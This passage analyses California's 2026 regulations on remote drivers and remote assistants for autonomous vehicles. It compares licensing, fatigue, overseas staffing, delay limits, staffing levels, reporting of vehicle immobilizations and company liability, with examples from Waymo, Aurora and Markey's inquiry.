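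California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft, would also require companies to submit photographs of operators' input devices, such as steering wheels and joysticks. The photographs could reveal an obvious driving station, but they can't show whether turning the wheel moves the car or only answers a query from its software, the distinction that Shi and colleagues consider decisive.

Every remote assistant must also be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. Real-time braking counts as remote driving, so the assistant presumably sends a command and the automated driving system (ADS) does the braking. This would be useful when a police officer wants a car to stay put but wrong on a railway crossing, so the assistant still needs to know where the car is.

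### Who may do the work?

The table compares the requirements in sections 227.38, for remote drivers, and 227.40, for remote assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit | One for each person | None |
| Driving licence | Valid for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | No more than one violation point, no at-fault crash with injuries or deaths, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No standard |
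| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |
| Fatigue | The company must explain how it will reduce the risk | No standard |
| Working hours | Truck drivers' limits, for heavy commercial vehicles only | No limit |

Both sections are in the testing part of the regulations, but the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing, describes them as applying to companies generally.

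An earlier draft would have required a permit for every assistant too. The DMV dropped this requirement, and companies instead keep their own lists of assistants, with each assistant's licence details and the requests they may answer. This saves a lot of paperwork for a company with hundreds of assistants. It also means the DMV doesn't check assistants before they start, so it depends on the company to remove anyone who is no longer eligible.

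The limits on working hours are harder to defend. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period. This limit doesn't apply to Aurora's specialists, who work 12-hour shifts, because they only advise. The California State Assembly points out that remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no limit, while taxi drivers must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving in a day. Fatigue can lead advisers to give wrong answers and drivers to miss hazards, so it would make sense to limit the hours of both.

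### Should operators need a US licence?

About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that none of the other six companies it examined had agents overseas or a similar licence policy. Motional waives its licence requirement for a few people who can't get a licence because of a physical disability.

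Markey's office argues that people who influence how a car drives on US roads should have passed a test on US road rules. This is the best argument for requiring a local licence, and compliance is easy to check. Interiano gives the more practical reason that the requirement lets Aurora look up applicants' driving records and reject those with serious offences.

Waymo replies that its overseas agents never drive the cars and that it trains them on local road rules. According to its letter, Waymo continuously checks their licences, requires clean driving records and good English, and retrains them every six months. It also screens applicants for colour blindness and tests their spatial recognition.

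Some of those tests are more relevant to the work than a driving licence is. A licence shows that someone can control a car from the driver's seat and knows the rules where it was issued, but not that they can read a street through cameras or notice that a question is ambiguous. Traffic laws also differ between US states, so an agent licensed in Michigan may still have to learn the rules in Texas. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came from an agent in Michigan, and a US licence requirement probably wouldn't have prevented it.

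The Motional exception shows another problem with the requirement. Someone who can't press a pedal may still know the traffic laws and give good advice. A better rule would require advisers to pass an independent test on the traffic laws of each state they serve and a test on the screens and tools they use. A full licence is a sensible minimum for remote drivers, but they also need to practise driving with signal delay.

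California requires both groups to hold a valid licence. The DMV told the Assembly committee that it accepts foreign licences, so companies may use remote staff abroad. Companies would probably find it harder to use remote drivers abroad, because those drivers must also be in a programme that sends their employer updates on their driving records.

### Should the work stay in the country?

The main argument for keeping the work in the United States is security. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes the senator's warning that overseas centres "may be more susceptible to physical takeover by hostile actors", who could then gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. His office adds that foreign rather than US laws may govern data protection and cybersecurity there. US investigators would also find it easier to inspect a centre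 and interview its staff in Michigan than abroad.

Waymo says it encrypts the link, requires agents to log in with a hardware key, bans personal devices from the operations floor and limits each account to the tools its user has a certificate for. Its cars can also reject unsafe guidance, so "driver-like control" seems to overstate what an intruder would gain.

But an intruder may be able to do harm just by stopping the cars. California requires every remote assistant to be able to immobilise a vehicle, so anyone who took over a centre might be able to stop many vehicles at once. The Wuhan stoppage, which trapped passengers on elevated roads, shows how serious that could be. Companies could limit how many cars one account can stop within a few minutes and require a second person's approval for more. Unlike a rule on location, this would also protect against a break-in at a US centre.

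Overseas centres also have the advantage that their agents can cover the American night while alert, since midnight to 6 a.m. in San Francisco is 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. in the Philippines in summer. Waymo mentions round-the-clock service as a reason for its mix of centres, though it doesn't say that it schedules people this way. Its Event Response Team works only in the United States.

### Should there be a limit on delay?

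For driverless vehicles, California requires a company's safety case (the structured argument that its system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk) to state the average and maximum delay between the vehicle and the remote assistant, and to describe how the company tested that its operations can handle those delays. Five of the seven companies didn't tell Markey their worst-case delay, so this requirement should give the DMV information that he couldn't get.

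The requirement mentions only remote assistants. Section 227.38 sets no requirement on delay for remote drivers, although delay does the most harm in remote driving. The DMV may well ask for the figure anyway.

An expiry time for each answer, as discussed earlier, would suit advice better than a fixed cap on delay. Regulators could check a cap, and a car could enforce it by refusing remote control when the link is slow, but research gives no basis for choosing a number for advice, as Markey's office acknowledges. A one-way cap of 200 milliseconds would rule out Waymo's Philippine centres at their typical delay, but it would also rule out Motional's US operators, who mostly advise cars that have stopped or are barely moving.

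A cap on the loop delay suits remote driving much better, especially one that depends on speed. For example, if a regulator allowed a car to travel no more than half a metre during the delay, the limit would be about 110 milliseconds at 10 mph, 220 at 5 mph and 560 at 2 mph. A rule of this kind would let a company with a slow link drive slowly instead of not at all. The Luxembourg research car, with its half-second delay, could go no faster than about 2 mph.

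### How many operators are enough?

California requires a company to describe how it assigns requests to remote assistants and how it decides how many assistants need to be available at a given time. The company's safety case must include response times. The state doesn't set a ratio of vehicles to assistants.

A fixed ratio would be easier to enforce, and it would stop a company from saving money by adding cars without adding operators. But it wouldn't account for surges in requests for help. One agent for every 20 cars would give Waymo's February fleet of 3,000 cars 150 agents, about twice as many as it had. That would be enough for the power cut imagined earlier, in which 500 cars each request help every five minutes and each session takes a minute. It would not be enough if 1,000 cars did so. On most nights, many of the 150 agents would have little to do, which would make it harder for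 them to stay alert. The ratio would also require just as many agents for cars that need less help.

Regulators could set a maximum waiting time instead and test it with drills. For example, a company could have to show how long the slowest 1% of requests take to reach an operator when a tenth of a city's cars request help at once. Companies could then choose whether to meet the limit by hiring more operators, improving their software or running fewer cars.

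Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to staff a dedicated phone line and answer calls from police, fire and ambulance services within 30 seconds. The same limit applies when an officer beside a car uses its voice link to reach someone. If companies comply, this will be a big improvement on the San Francisco power cut, when one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo.

The person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicle. Thirty seconds is plenty if that means knowing where the car is and that it has stopped, but may be barely enough if it means understanding the scene around the car. Operators in Scholtz's trials needed about 29 seconds even when the vehicle reported what had gone wrong. Britain's 2020 guidelines for trials are even stricter, asking remote operators to match a safety driver.

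Answering a dispatcher quickly also doesn't move a stuck car, and if no roadside crew is available, the dispatcher just learns that sooner. Emergency officials can now message companies to keep their cars out of an area, and the January draft gave a company two minutes to pass the instruction on to its fleet. This should keep more cars from arriving, but it can't free those already stuck.

### What must companies record?

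California now requires companies to report "vehicle immobilizations" instead of disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over or the automation switched off. Each report must state how long the vehicle was stopped, what the company tried before someone moved it by hand, whether it was on railway tracks or blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilized at the same time.

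A stop counts in these reports only if the vehicle was in an active lane, couldn't continue, and needed a crew, a driver at the scene or a remote driver to move it. If a remote assistant's advice gets it going again, the stop doesn't count. Only about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stoppages during the San Francisco power cut would count, because in the others the car eventually drove on by itself. The reports will show how often Tesla, for example, has to drive a stuck car remotely in California, but they won't include the request rates that all seven companies refused to give Markey.

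Sections 227.38 and 227.40 also require companies to record who may do which task, but not the car's requests or the operator's responses. Waymo, Tesla, Aurora and Zoox all told Markey that they log their remote sessions, so a rule to preserve those logs after a crash or traffic violation, with the video the operator saw, would add little burden. Investigators would need all of this to tell whether a bad response came from carelessness, a confusing request or frozen video.

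### Who is liable?

California places most of the responsibility on the company. An operator can be an employee, a contractor or someone else the company appoints, but in each case the company must not let an unqualified person do the work. This matters for Waymo, which uses outside vendors to help supervise its agents in the Philippines.

When a driverless car breaks a traffic law in California, a police officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the car could have injured someone. The Assembly paper dates this power from 1 January 2026, while the legal blog Inside Global Tech gives 1 July. If a remote assistant caused a violation by wrongly telling a car that a school bus's signals were off, the notice would go to the company, because the ADS was still driving.

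Remote driving fits this system less well. A notice applies to violations in "autonomous mode", when the ADS is performing the driving task. A remotely driven car may not be in that mode, but it isn't in "conventional mode" either, because that requires a driver in the driver's seat. An officer at the roadside may be unable to tell who or what was driving. The DMV could fix this by making the company responsible for violations whether the ADS or a remote driver was driving.

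The notice also carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and could lose their licence after enough violations. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) analyses SB 1246, a bill that would create civil penalties for companies that break its rules on remote assistants, remote drivers and local incident technicians. It is unclear whether the bill became law.

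The DMV's new power to restrict a company's operations may be a stronger incentive. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023, after a series of incidents, it had to get Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Now it can order a company to run fewer cars, avoid certain areas or hours, or put a person in the vehicle. This power is particularly useful for staffing problems because the DMV can limit the fleet to the number of cars the company's operators can support.

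None of these measures compensates a person who gets hurt. In a lawsuit, the injured person might blame the operator's answer, the wording of the question, the software that acted on the answer or the company's staffing. The company holds nearly all the evidence about each, so a duty to preserve and disclose session logs would matter as much to the injured person as a rule about who pays.
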